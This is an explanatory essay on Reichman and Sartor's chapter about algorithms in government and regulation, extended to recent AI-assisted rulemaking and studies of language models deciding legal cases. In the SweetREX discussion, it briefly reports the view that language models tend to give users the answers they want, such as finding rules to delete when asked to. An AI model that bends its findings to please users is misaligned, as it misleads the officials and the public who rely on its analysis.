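# Amnon Reichman and Giovanni Sartor on algorithms and regulation

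## The chapter and its picture of algorithms in law

*Algorithms and Regulation* (2021), by Amnon Reichman and Giovanni Sartor, is a book chapter of about fifty pages on algorithms in government. Reichman is a professor of constitutional law at the University of Haifa, where he directs a centre for cyber, law and policy. Sartor teaches legal informatics, the study of computing in law, at Bologna and at the European University Institute in Florence. Their chapter opens the second part of *Constitutional Challenges in the Algorithmic Society*, a collection they edited with Hans-W. Micklitz, Oreste Pollicino and two others. Cambridge University Press published it online in November 2021 and in print in 2022.

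Reichman and Sartor treat algorithms both as tools a state regulates with and as things it has to regulate, and they ask how much official judgment a legal system may hand to machines. Nobody seems to have published a substantial reply to the chapter, so the objections worth weighing come from writers who addressed the same questions in response to others.

The abstract shown for Reichman and Sartor's chapter on the publisher's page and in the European University Institute's repository almost certainly belongs to the preceding chapter, Francesca Galli's *Law Enforcement and Data-Driven Predictions at the National and EU Level*. It is about big data, criminal justice and the presumption of innocence, while Reichman and Sartor discuss policing only as one use of algorithms among many. Galli's introduction also contains whole sentences of the abstract nearly word for word. The publisher's abstracts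 have evidently been shifted by one place, since the page for Galli's chapter shows one that fits chapter 6, and the page for chapter 6, *Human Rights and Algorithmic Impact Assessment for Predictive Policing*, shows one that fits chapter 5.

### What the authors count as an algorithm

Reichman and Sartor define an algorithm as a sequence of instructions that unambiguously specifies the steps towards a goal and their order. The executor, whether a clerk or a computer, must be able to perform each step exactly, either because the step is basic (press a button, add two digits) or because the executor already has an algorithm for it. Execution should require no new thinking. Competent executors who start from the same input should therefore reach the same result, though Reichman and Sartor allow for algorithms with an element of chance.

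Such instructions can combine steps by sequence, condition and repetition. An invented child-benefit rule uses all three. The benefits office looks up the household's yearly income and then subtracts the yearly rent, which is a sequence. It refuses the claim if the remainder is 20,000 euros or more, which is a condition. Otherwise, it goes through the children on the form one by one until none is left, adding 50 euros a month for each child under sixteen, which is a repetition. A family with an income of 24,000 euros, a rent of 6,000 and children aged nine and seventeen has a remainder of 18,000, so it passes the test and receives 50 euros a month for the younger child.

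If the wording were changed so that the money went to each child who "lives with" the claimant, the procedure would stop at a boy who spends alternate weeks with each parent, because somebody would have to decide what "lives with" means.

Reichman and Sartor understand regulation about as broadly as they understand algorithms. They divide it into three dimensions. One is the regulatory process, which begins with political or economic pressure to solve a problem. Regulators then set goals, gather data, compare possible measures, write the chosen one into legal norms, enforce it, and finally check whether the problem has eased. Another dimension is regulatory modalities, the types of measure open to a regulator: information duties, permits and licences, civil, administrative and criminal liability, taxes and subsidies, and insurance schemes.

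A regulatory approach is the regulator's general attitude to the people it regulates. To reduce a factory's smoke, for example, command and control might require a particular filter. Performance-based regulation would set an emissions limit and let the owner decide how to meet it, while managerial regulation would require the owner to write and follow a plan for reducing emissions. The last two approaches leave room for the state to share the work with industry.

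Algorithms can serve as a tool in each of these dimensions. A program may sort the data on which a policy rests, calculate a tax, or read emissions meters continuously, which makes a performance limit practical to enforce. Algorithms can also be the object of regulation. A lender's credit-scoring system, for example, may be the problem that starts the regulatory process, and the state must then choose a measure and an attitude for dealing with it. An agency may well use algorithms to supervise firms that run on algorithms, and Reichman and Sartor expect some tension there.

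### The dispute over mechanical law

The question of how far law can work by exact instructions is older than computers. The sociologist Max Weber saw predictable procedure as a mark of modern bureaucracy. He argued that capitalist enterprises need to calculate, so they need courts and offices whose conduct follows from fixed general norms, "just like the expected performance of a machine". He also noticed an opposite tendency, towards what he called material justice, where officials pursue interests and values that no code can list in full.

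Lawyers who compared law to a machine mostly meant it as a criticism. In 1908 the American legal theorist Roscoe Pound attacked what he called "mechanical jurisprudence", the automatic application of precedents, statutes and legal concepts. He warned that law applied this way would drift away from citizens' sense of fair play and become too rigid to meet new conditions. Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a US Supreme Court justice, likewise denied that general propositions decide concrete cases. He wanted judges to weigh a law's ends, the means of reaching them and what would be given up in the process.

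Reichman and Sartor shrewdly observe that Holmes rejected deduction from rules without rejecting calculation. On his view, a judge needs better knowledge of social facts, a clear statement of the goal and a good formula for costs, but need not question the goal itself. A machine that optimises towards a given goal could therefore do much of what Holmes requires of a judge. It could not do what later schools require, because they hold that legal reasoning also means balancing several values against one another and justifying the balance to the people who must live under it.

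Hans Kelsen and H. L. A. Hart, two analytical philosophers of law, differed on how much a norm can settle. Kelsen thought a norm supplies only a frame, and every decision under it is partly undetermined. Hart more cautiously thought a rule has a core of typical cases, which the legislator had in mind, and a penumbra of doubtful ones, in which an official has to choose between competing interests. Under the benefit rule, a girl who sleeps every night at her mother's house is in the core of "lives with", while the boy with two homes is in the penumbra.

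Whether Hart or Kelsen is right matters a good deal for automation. If Hart is right, an office could let a program decide the core cases and pass the rest to people, provided somebody can tell the core from the penumbra. That is harder than it looks, because a rule's purpose may move the line. If the benefit exists to pay for a child's meals, perhaps the boy counts in both households. If Kelsen is right, no set of cases is wholly free of judgment, and an office that automates the easy ones has made a choice about them too, even if nobody noticed.

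Some theorists, among them Niklas Luhmann and Frederick Schauer, defend clear if-then rules, arguing that citizens and officials need to know where they stand. Reichman and Sartor give this view one sentence before reporting an "apparent consensus" that rules alone cannot drive legal decisions. This seems a little hasty, since a defender of rules can agree that some judgment is unavoidable and still hold that legislators can choose to need less of it.

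Reichman and Sartor note that public agencies make far more legal decisions than judges do. In tax and social security, agencies apply dense rules that involve a lot of arithmetic and were meant to limit discretion. Other rules require people to submit their data in a precise form. As a result, standard cases are decided the same way every time, and the decisions withstand challenge. Reichman and Sartor see a limit even here, because the wording of the law may exclude a claimant in obvious need, and in many legal systems a court may set aside a rule that defeats the purpose of its own statute.

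Exact instructions fit less well outside such fields. They work poorly for standards such as "reasonable care", which lack the precise conditions found in rules, such as "over 50 km/h". They also work poorly where several norms apply and none clearly prevails. A further difficulty in common-law countries is that a judge may refine a rule while applying it to a case.

Reichman and Sartor conclude that algorithmic instructions govern the human application of law "only to a limited extent". Their reason is that an official's instructions cover which rules to apply, which quantities to calculate and which goals to pursue, but not how to understand a sentence, reconstruct an event from conflicting stories, guess a motive from behaviour or see that a new case resembles an old one. Officials bring those abilities to the job and could not write most of them down.

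### Limits of people and limits of algorithms

Reichman and Sartor depart from the older debate, which concerns human officials, by asking whether the difficulty lies in algorithms themselves or in the people who have to follow them. They borrow the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between two aspects of the mind. System 1 works automatically, quickly and with little effort, as when a person recognises a friend's face. System 2 is the effortful attention that tasks such as long division require.

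Following written instructions draws on System 2, whose capacity is small. A clerk given too many steps performs worse, even on tasks that the same clerk does effortlessly when left alone. A person could not recognise a face by working through a list of measurements between eyes and chin, however exact. So people cannot follow instructions to do some tasks that they otherwise do with ease, those that involve perception, creativity and choice. A computer may still be able to do these tasks by following instructions, because it can work through billions of steps without tiring. Reichman and Sartor cite Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, who described the mind as a society of simple modules, none of them intelligent.

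The argument only removes an objection. The fact that people fail at a task when they follow instructions is no evidence that machines must fail at it, or that they will succeed. Reichman and Sartor acknowledge this, writing in 2021 that machines could do some tasks that need fresh thought but not others. Machines can do far more now. Language models handle several of the functions on the authors' own list, including generating language and drawing analogies, which makes this step of the argument look better than it did then. But the old complaint was partly about who ought to choose between values. Greater computing power cannot resolve that question, and Reichman and Sartor want human judgment to remain part of those choices.

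### From databases to learned models

Governments came to machine learning in stages, which Reichman and Sartor describe as three revolutions. In the first, states used computers for routine work within existing procedures. Early machines broke codes and computed the paths of shells, and the firm that became IBM had automated the processing of census data before computers existed. The larger change in everyday administration came with databases of taxpayers, patients, firms and offenders. Officials who had relied on paper now worked in a hybrid system of people and machines, although the division of labour stayed the same, with computers supplying data and doing calculations.

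The Internet brought the second revolution, because it joined computing power to fast communication between agencies, citizens and firms. To describe its effects the authors turn to Christopher Hood and Helen Margetts, who in *The Tools of Government in the Digital Age* (2007) list four resources with which a government learns about society and acts on it:

- Nodality is a government's position at the centre of channels of communication. Online, an agency can publish information in bulk and send out tax forms that it has already filled in.
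- Authority is legal power. With more data on its citizens, a state can detect some tax and traffic violations automatically and trigger a response.
- Treasure is money and other exchangeable property. Payments go electronic, and programs work out tax credits or vary a fare by the hour and the passenger's age.
- Organisation is the administrative apparatus itself, to which street cameras, satellites and other networked sensors now belong.

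Nearly everything on this impressive list is routine, and much of it is calculation from data the agency already holds. Artificial intelligence, the third revolution, is the one that could go beyond routine work, and Reichman and Sartor explain why by contrasting two ways of building a system.

For decades researchers assumed that people had to write down the knowledge a machine would use. An expert system has a knowledge base, which holds rules and concepts from a field such as medicine or tax law, and an inference engine, which draws conclusions from them. People create both parts, and only people can change them. The system can hold more rules than anyone could remember, but its makers still have to foresee the cases and keep the rules consistent. A working system also needed tacit and common-sense knowledge, and the need to express all of it in a formal language became known as the knowledge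 representation bottleneck. For the benefit rule, that would mean listing in advance every arrangement under which a child might or might not "live with" an adult. Expert systems succeeded in parts of tax and social security administration, mostly in work that other programs were already doing.

John Morison and Adam Harkens, whom Reichman and Sartor cite, share Pound's worry about petrified law. They fear that knowledge engineers would interpret a norm once and that the program would then apply their reading to everybody, with no room for argument. Citing Surend Dayal and Peter Johnson, Reichman and Sartor mention a possible reply, that an interpretation in explicit logical form shows challengers exactly what to dispute, and that a correction to it reaches every user at once. This reply is good as long as people can see the rules and somebody has the job of correcting them.

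A learned model needs no such written knowledge. Suppose an office gives a learning program 100,000 old benefit claims, each with the official's decision. The program searches for correlations between the features of the claims and the decisions, and stores them in a model. The model may consist of decision trees or rules, or it may be a neural network, which stores the correlations as numerical weights on the connections between many small units. Another program applies the model to new claims. If the old claims most like the new one ended in refusal, it proposes refusal. Nobody has defined "lives with". Perhaps officials usually paid for boys with two homes, and the model has linked payment to a second address on the form, or to some detail that no statute mentions.

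This method, supervised learning, is the most common of three. In reinforcement learning, the program also adjusts to rewards and penalties for the results of its own actions, so someone must first decide what counts as success. In unsupervised learning, the program receives no right answers and groups similar items. In the chapter's example, it might show that injuries in a set of bail cases are associated with drugs and not with weapons, which had been the expected link.

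A learned model satisfies Reichman and Sartor's definition because the processor still runs it as exact arithmetic. They call it a complex algorithm that a learning algorithm has constructed, with people specifying at most some of its features. The breadth of the definition is a drawback here, because it doesn't separate repeatable results from foreseeable ones. Weber valued fixed norms because an outsider could work out the result beforehand. When the clerk applied the benefit rule, the result was both repeatable and foreseeable. A trained neural network can give the same answer to the same claim every time, but neither the claimant nor the official may be able to predict it.

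The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt had already drawn a similar distinction, between code-driven and data-driven regulation, in *Algorithmic regulation and the rule of law* (2018), where she also asked whether legal prediction by machine learning should count as law or merely as regulation. Reichman and Sartor distinguish algorithms by where the criteria for a decision come from. In their terms, an "application algorithm" applies criteria already fixed by law, while a "discretionary algorithm" is a learning system that may itself produce the criteria.

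## How prediction becomes an official decision

A learned model makes predictions, which are not in themselves decisions. *Algorithms and Regulation* uses "prediction" in the broad sense of Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, who define it as filling in missing information from available information. The missing information may concern the future (whether a defendant will flee before trial) or the present (whether an X-ray shows a tumour). As predictions become cheap, Reichman and Sartor expect machines to take over many that people now make, and agencies to predict far more than before and collect more data to do so.

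An agency still has to turn the prediction into an act, such as a refusal, a fine or an inspection. The chapter describes four ways of doing this, which differ in who chooses between competing values and when.

### From a score to an act

In the most familiar arrangement, a person uses the prediction to make the decision. A program estimates how likely a defendant is to flee or reoffend, and a judge then weighs the defendant's liberty against public safety. Reichman and Sartor call leaving this decision to a person "ultimately a normative choice", since an agency could have automated it. Someone has already made another value choice by having the program predict flight rather than, say, whether the defendant would lose a job while in jail.

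A fixed rule can take the judge's place. For example, a lender may tell its system to reject every applicant whose predicted chance of default is above some threshold. Whoever sets the threshold makes the value choice for everyone before seeing any of the cases. In *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (2021), the American administrative-law scholar Cary Coglianese imagines such a rule for disability benefits. A system would read claimants' medical records and work out whether they reach a specified probability of qualifying. Changing the threshold from 50% to 80% could change the outcome for thousands of people, even with the same model.

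Sometimes nobody can write such a rule, but people can say what they want to achieve. A system can then learn which actions help achieve it. An advertising program, for instance, tries messages on different kinds of users and keeps the messages that get clicks. People make the value choice when they define the goal, and Reichman and Sartor think the definition leaves something out. The seller's profit, the consumers' interests and general fairness are all at stake, but the program maximizes a single proxy, the number of clicks, regardless of how this affects them. If a benefits office rewarded a program for closing files quickly, it might learn to send long requests for documents, because many people with good claims would give up.

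An agency could reduce this loss by scoring several aims at once, but it would then have to measure each one and decide how much each counts relative to the others. This is easy for investment returns but hard for most of what a public office does.

Where even the goal is unclear, a system can imitate past decisions, like the model trained on old benefit claims. The chapter explains well why law tends to rely on this approach. A doctor can often tell whether a diagnosis was right by whether the patient gets better, but no later event shows whether a judge read a will correctly, so the only "right answers" available for training are earlier judges' decisions. A system trained on them reproduces both the judges' good sense and their prejudices. Its value choices come from past officials and whoever selected the records, and perhaps nobody ever stated them.

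Whether the output counts as a forecast or as advice depends on the reader. A prediction that the court will probably grant bail is a forecast to a defence lawyer but a suggestion to the judge who decides on bail.

### Three kinds of algorithm in one benefits office

Reichman and Sartor distinguish three capacities in which a state acts. It is an operator when it fights a war, sends out police patrols or manages its own staff. It is an administrator when it carries out a regulatory scheme by issuing licences, collecting taxes or paying benefits. It is a lawmaker when it devises and enacts a policy.

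Reichman and Sartor also distinguish application and discretionary algorithms from a third kind, the "policy algorithm", which assesses a whole regulatory scheme. It might estimate how pupils would perform under different ways of regulating schools, or how traffic would respond to different planning policies. It is used to find good means to ends that the policymaker chooses.

The same kind of algorithm can serve the state in more than one capacity. The state acts as operator when it uses a learned model to pick the streets for tonight's patrols, and as administrator when it uses a similar model to pick tax returns for audit. Reichman and Sartor point out that forecasts of crime and tax evasion are useful to policymakers too. The categories can also overlap, because "application" and "discretionary" refer to where the criteria come from, while "policy" refers to what the system is about.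 A policy algorithm can therefore be a learned model as well, as they acknowledge.

In a hypothetical example that is not from the chapter, a benefits office could use all three kinds of algorithm to reduce fraud. Suppose the law requires a check on every claim whose stated income differs from the tax record by more than 10%. A program that compares the two figures and lists the claims to be checked is an application algorithm, because the legislature has chosen the criterion.

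Even this program may involve more choice than its name suggests. If the statute doesn't specify whether a one-off bonus counts as income, for example, the programmer has to decide. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha argues in *AI, the Rule of Law, and Algorithmic Rule by Law* (2026) that turning legal text into code is a deeply normative act and may lead to a "rule of coders". Morison and Harkens had a similar worry about knowledge engineers.

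Now suppose the office trains a model on old claims that it has already investigated. The model may find that fraud goes with a new bank account and a recent change of address, a combination that no statute mentions. This is a discretionary algorithm. It gives each new claim a probability of fraud, *p*, and the office still needs a rule for acting on it. If a check costs 200 and uncovered fraud brings back 1,000, a check pays when

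1,000*p* − 200 > 0, so *p* > 20%.

A check also hurts honest people, who may wait weeks for money they need. If the office counts that harm as 300 for each honest claimant it checks, a check is worthwhile only when

1,000*p* − 200 − 300(1 − *p*) > 0, so *p* > 500/1,300, or about 38%.

Take a claim with a score of 30%. If the office ignores the harm, checking it brings an expected gain of 100. If the office counts the harm, checking it brings an expected loss of 110. The model's prediction is the same both times, and no amount of data on fraud could have supplied the figure of 300. (The sums also assume that the scores are honest, so that about 30 in every 100 claims scored at 30% really are fraudulent.)

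A policy algorithm would evaluate whether the office should be hunting for fraud this way at all. Suppose the office receives 10,000 claims a year, 500 of them fraudulent, and the model flags 500 claims and is right about half of them. The office recovers 250,000, spends 100,000 on checks and causes harm valued at 75,000, for a net benefit of 75,000. The policy algorithm might estimate that filling in everyone's income directly from tax records would cost 10 per claim and prevent four in five frauds. That would save 400,000 at a cost of 100,000, for a net benefit of 300,000. On these figures, the office should fill in incomes from tax records instead of scoring claims. But the estimate leaves out whatever people lose when a benefits office can read all their tax records, because nobody put a price on it. This is the proxy problem again, at the level of policy, where one omission affects the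 whole scheme.

### Other ways of sorting the same systems

Smuha sorts systems by how much they leave for a person to do. In her 2024 book she illustrates this with a speed camera on a Belgian motorway. A decision system measures the speed and issues the fine. A recommendation system proposes a fine for an official to approve. A support system reports the speed and leaves the rest to the official. These categories are separate from Reichman and Sartor's, since the same fraud model could start checks itself, recommend them or only display its score. A claimant needs Smuha's classification to find out whose decision to dispute, and Reichman and Sartor's to find out where the criteria came from.

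Coglianese distinguishes systems that decide individual claims, which he calls "algorithmic adjudication," from systems that make general rules, which he calls "robotic rulemaking." The chapter draws a similar contrast between single cases and policy, but its policy algorithms only inform the people who make the rules.

Coglianese is also more hopeful. Machine-learning systems need people to specify a goal in mathematical terms, and he thinks this could push legislators to write clearer statutes. Reichman and Sartor worry about everything the mathematical proxy leaves out. They could both be right, because a legislature that had to write "300" into its benefits law would have to answer for the number but would still have left out the harms it couldn't quantify.

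### When officials predict themselves

Some agencies now apply prediction to their own work. Reichman and Sartor report that officials handling certain procedures see a message such as "97% of cases like that are decided in this or that way". The aim is sensible, since officials have limited time and the message helps them deal quickly with routine files and save their attention for unusual ones. A person either approves each decision ("in the loop") or supervises the system and can step in ("over the loop").

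The message could entrench past practice. For example, officials might refuse 97 of every 100 claims of some type and grant three because someone read those files closely and noticed something. If the message leads busy colleagues to overlook two of every three such claims the next year, the refusal rate rises to 99%. The practice then looks more settled, although nobody has reconsidered it, and a model trained on the new records will predict refusal more strongly. Reichman and Sartor raise this worry in general terms but give no evidence that it has happened, and they say that the effect on officials "remains to be seen". The message might even do some good, for example by prompting a supervisor to ask why 3% of claims were granted. Much depends on whether officials have to explain decisions that depart from the pattern but not those that follow it.

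"Predictive justice" is the same idea applied to courts. Reichman and Sartor weren't impressed by the results available in 2021. Accuracy was low, and some systems relied on who the judges, lawyers and parties were, which has little to do with the law. Some experiments worked out the result of a decided case from sections of the court's own opinion, which isn't prediction in the ordinary sense. Citing Floris Bex and Henry Prakken, they add that a judge's task is to give an appropriate and justified decision, not to guess what colleagues would do. But they take seriously the possibility that forecasts will become reliable. Parties might then sue less because they would know the likely result, and the law would be more certain. Judges might also conform more, and the law would become rigid in the way Pound feared.

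### Steering people without telling them the rule

Reichman and Sartor also consider systems that influence people before any decision is issued, by nudging them. A nudge shapes a choice without forbidding anything, for example by ticking one answer on a form in advance. Learning systems can identify which nudge works on each group and target that group separately, whether or not its members notice. A regulator could use such systems to steer large numbers of people. A regulated firm could use them too, perhaps to nudge the regulator's own staff.

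Reichman and Sartor fear two futures. In one, technology replaces norms, and the state arranges things so that people do what it wants without being told. A door opens only for people whom a scanner identifies, a car stops working, a fine leaves a bank account automatically, or small personal rewards and penalties push people towards a purpose that nobody has told them about. A default setting is much harder to object to than a law, which people can break or object to because it is a statement they can understand.

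In the other future, people still receive guidance, but only as particular instructions. An app might tell a benefit claimant not to move in with a partner before March, because the system has calculated that this best serves its policy goals. The claimant could not see any rule behind the advice. Reichman and Sartor compare such citizens to a driver who follows a GPS turn by turn and has no map. If anything, the comparison understates the state's control, because drivers choose their own destination and here the state would choose it for them.

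Reichman and Sartor argue that the state must continue to express its norms in human language, and that people's interpretation of that language must remain the standard for judging what the machines do. In the best-documented recent experiments, machines read and write the words of the law, whereas in 2021 it was natural to see the threat as a move away from words.

### Machines that write and repeal rules

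In the summer of 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body set up under President Trump, presented a tool called SweetREX to the US housing department, HUD. Its guide for reviewers, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), became public after the legal group Democracy Forward obtained it through freedom-of-information requests. A language model reviews the department's regulations section by section, marking in a spreadsheet whether a statute requires each section and which parts to delete. Staff agree or disagree with these entries. The software then drafts the legal documents for the repeal, sorts the public's comments into groups of arguments, and drafts the final rule after staff pick the arguments they want. According to the guide, the tool cuts the time needed by 93%.

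It also promises that staff "make all the decisions", which in Smuha's terms would make SweetREX a recommendation system. But the guide describes elimination as "the default case". Reviewers are asked for three or four sentences of reasons to keep a section that the tool would delete, but need only one to delete a section that it would keep. To agree with a deletion, they only have to select "agree". For an official with several hundred rows to review, keeping sections that the tool would delete takes noticeably more work than agreeing to delete them.

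The tool's effect is uncertain. In July 2025 The Independent, citing a Washington Post story, reported that DOGE wanted to cut about half of roughly 200,000 federal rules and had already used its tool on more than 1,000 sections at HUD. But FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD* reports that the documents don't show whether HUD wrote or rescinded any rule based on the tool's output, and that the department's inventory of AI uses doesn't list the tool.

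SweetREX is a "policy algorithm" only in a loose sense. It deals with whole rules rather than single cases, but the chapter describes a policy algorithm as one that estimates what a measure will do in the world, and SweetREX mainly reads texts and compares them with nine criteria. It does make a basic estimate of economic impact, with a more complex one promised for later. In a way it resembles an application algorithm whose "cases" are regulations. Some of its criteria are legal tests, such as whether a rule goes beyond the best reading of its statute. Others are standards, such as whether a rule's costs appear to outweigh its public benefits, or whether it unjustifiably holds back innovation. A model that applies these standards has to supply most of their content itself, which makes the algorithm discretionary.

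The US Department of Transportation's plan goes further: in January 2026, ProPublica reported that the department intended to write regulations with Google's Gemini. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told staff that the model could do 80% to 90% of the work. He typed in a topic, and Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of a proposed rule, although one employee recalled that the text of the regulation was missing. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and told colleagues, "We want good enough." The department had already used AI to draft one unpublished aviation rule, according to a staff member briefed on it.

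This looks like the robotic rulemaking that Coglianese foresaw, but he was hopeful because the algorithms he had in mind can't run until someone has defined the goal exactly. A language model can work from a few keywords and fill the gaps with whatever usually appears in such documents, so legislators feel no pressure to be clear. Imitation is the closest match among the chapter's four routes, since the model has learned how regulations generally read and its user supplies the direction.

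That combination carries its own risk, which the lawyer Jordan Ascher describes in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). Language models tend to produce the answers users want, so one instructed to look for rules to delete will probably find them. Ascher thinks agencies can still use the models much as they would a junior colleague, to survey the literature, develop arguments against a proposal and improve a draft. But he wants agencies to use them only where staff can check the result with less effort than doing the work themselves. Checking that a rule agrees with every relevant precedent is harder than checking it against one named judgment, and some of SweetREX's findings about statutory authority may be just as hard to check.

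Virginia's project is closer to the chapter's idea of comparing alternatives. Its governor ordered an AI review of all the state's regulations in July 2025. According to the magazine Reason, the review must check whether each regulation has a basis in statute, whether it duplicates or conflicts with other law, how it compares with rules in surrounding states, and whether shorter wording would have the same effect. It's hard to say what the software has contributed. At the end of the governor's term, the Virginia Office of Regulatory Management claimed to have streamlined 35% of the state's regulations, but Route Fifty's *Inside Virginia's AI-driven streamlining of regulations* (2025) reports that the state had already cut its requirements by 26.8% when the order came out.

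The chapter's categories have no obvious place for a system that drafts both a norm and the reasons for it. Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) carries an abstract by the administrative-law scholar Bridget Dooling. She writes that US agencies are using AI to write regulations but don't acknowledge it for specific rules, and that readers can't reliably detect it. She accepts that AI can help, but regards policy decisions as "human terrain". A regulation drafted by Gemini would meet Reichman and Sartor's demand for norms in human language. Its preamble would also give reasons in good English, but a citizen reading it couldn't tell whether any official had ever held them.

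## Why the authors limit delegation to machines

*Algorithms and Regulation* contains two arguments against handing official judgment to machines, and its authors often switch between them within a paragraph. The first is that machines can't apply law properly because they process text without understanding it. The second is that only moral agents should exercise power over people, even where a machine would make fewer mistakes. The arguments need separate treatment because better machines weaken only the first.

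### The argument from capability

Reichman and Sartor start from the familiar point that a rule's purpose, or some other norm, may call for an exception to its wording.

The invented benefit rule, for example, refuses any household with 20,000 euros or more left after rent. Suppose a widow has 20,300 because her employer paid some of the previous year's wages late. The wording excludes her, even though she is short of money and the rule exists to help families who are. An official has to treat the rule as binding but be ready to depart from it. Reichman and Sartor call this discretion "a feature, not a bug", because it ties the words of a rule to the purpose that makes the rule worth obeying.

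They doubt that an algorithm could do the same. It works towards a yes or a no, and uses an approximation where it can't reach one directly. They borrow Leibniz's idea of "blind thought", which is reasoning with words without having in mind the things they refer to. A translation program turns one string of words into another without understanding what either refers to. In their view, a system that predicts appeals likewise links patterns of text to outcomes without understanding the dispute.

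Several researchers have tested whether a machine weighs a rule against the circumstances as a judge would, which is easier to test than whether it understands a case.

### How language models decide cases

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had earlier run on 31 US federal judges. The task was a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges but not GPT-4o, which responded strongly to precedent, as students had in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model decide more like a judge, but none worked.

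In a later experiment, human judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models made no mistakes, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026. But the experiment counted any departure from the law as an error. Where the law sets a standard, a judge who departs from the expected answer may be using discretion the standard allows. Posner didn't treat the models' record as a clear victory. He noted that law students also apply the law rigidly, and asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges.

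The best evidence for Reichman and Sartor's worry comes from Katz and Zamir's *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the rule against the justice of the case, but the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and ignored the law when told to do justice. The models were only somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy for a litigant or to predict what a judge would do.

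Reichman and Sartor predicted this failure, though its cause may not be the one they gave. A model that can decide by the rule or by the justice of the case, depending on its instructions, can evidently recognize what makes a result unfair. It failed to consider the rule and the justice of the case together. This seems to be more a problem of following the prompt too closely than of missing the relevant facts, and developers may find it easier to fix for that reason.

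Newer models do much better. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JusticeAxis*, collected 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries, with recordings, images and text. For every case, lawyers wrote three judgments. One gives the court's actual decision, another applies the statute regardless of the circumstances, and another argues from legal grounds that the record doesn't support. Models had to produce a charge, an outcome and a sentence, and the researchers checked which of the three judgments each result came closest to. These are the shares for five of the models, over 128 cases:

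| Model | Court's decision | Rigid application | Unsupported grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 93.8% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.6% | 5.5% | 3.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.4% | 11.7% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.7% | 14.8% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34.4% | 20.3% | 45.3% |

GPT-5.6 came closest to the court in 120 of 128 cases. Seven of its eight misses were too rigid, so the old tendency remains but is much weaker. The two smaller open models at the bottom of the table mostly erred by being too loose. An agency that ran a small model on its own computers, say to protect personal data, might therefore get loose reasoning when it expected rigidity.

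The test is limited because it scores outcomes, not the quality of the reasoning, and because the models received the relevant statutes, precedents and background with each case. Some cases may also have been in their training data, since the recordings were public. Even so, these results make it hard to maintain that machines can't take account of circumstances.

Performance may still vary a lot between legal tasks. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested earlier models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. On average the models got 72% of the facts right, but their legal reasoning scored below 40%. One comment from the judges who marked the answers was "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully".

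### The argument from principle

Even if a machine passed a "legal Turing Test", meaning that nobody could tell its decisions from those of a competent official, Reichman and Sartor would still want a person in or over the loop. The rule of law, as they understand it, restrains whim, arbitrariness and corrupt self-interest, but it remains a way for people to govern people. They think those who make and apply the law should be moral agents capable of empathy.

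Every legal system makes mistakes that somebody has to live with. Reichman and Sartor's most distinctive reason for limiting delegation is that people can tolerate these mistakes more easily when a human makes them. In their view, collective decisions depend on a degree of solidarity, which comes from a shared sense of what it feels like to suffer harm. An official who wrongly refuses a benefit can imagine being unable to pay the rent. Because a machine can't imagine this, they think its mistakes are harder to justify to the people who bear them, even if it makes fewer overall.

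Keeping officials for the sake of empathy commits Reichman and Sartor to defending the additional mistakes those officials may make. In an invented example, officials wrongly refuse 8 of every 100 valid claims, and a program wrongly refuses 3. Out of 10,000 valid claims, the officials turn away 800 families and the program 300. An office that keeps its officials has to explain to 500 more families why empathy was worth the loss of their benefits.

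If the claim about tolerance is psychological, it needs evidence, and Reichman and Sartor offer none. If it is moral, it presumably depends on the official having exercised empathy. A clerk who refuses a family's file in two minutes because a screen shows that 97% of such cases end in refusal has exercised little empathy toward them.

Reichman and Sartor say the argument holds at least as long as the machine makes some errors, so it might not apply to a machine that never erred. But they count as an error any failure to fit the means to the law's purposes or to respect the law's underlying values. In a contested case, nobody could show that a decision was free of such errors.

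Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi gives a version of the argument that doesn't depend on empathy. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, he grants that an AI system might accurately predict how a good judge would decide. But the prediction would still come from correlations between things like patterns of syntax, and a valid judicial decision has to rest on the right kind of rationale. This argument explains better than the appeal to solidarity why a person might object to a machine's decision even when the result is correct.

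Posner raises a similar doubt, that the reasons a model writes may not be what produced its answer. But he adds that judges' published reasons often differ from how they actually decide, so the objection applies to them too. His preference for human judges is more modest. When a case could go either way, he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it".

The usual reply to such worries is that critics should compare machines with real officials, not perfect ones. Reichman and Sartor fairly report Coglianese's version of this reply, in which a biased program still makes decisions fairer if the officials it replaces were more biased, and an agency can adjust a program more precisely than it can adjust its staff. They also cite Kahneman's observation that simple algorithms often beat human intuition, even in judging people's abilities.

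The reply works well against anyone who rejects a program merely because it errs, but it does little against the argument from principle, which is meant to hold even if the machine errs less. The reply also requires an agreed measure of error. There is no such measure for deciding whether the judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment were wrong to be moved by a sympathetic defendant, so the result could count for or against human judgment.

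### Three questions from administrative law

Administrative law puts the argument from principle in more practical terms by asking who may decide, by what process, and on what grounds.

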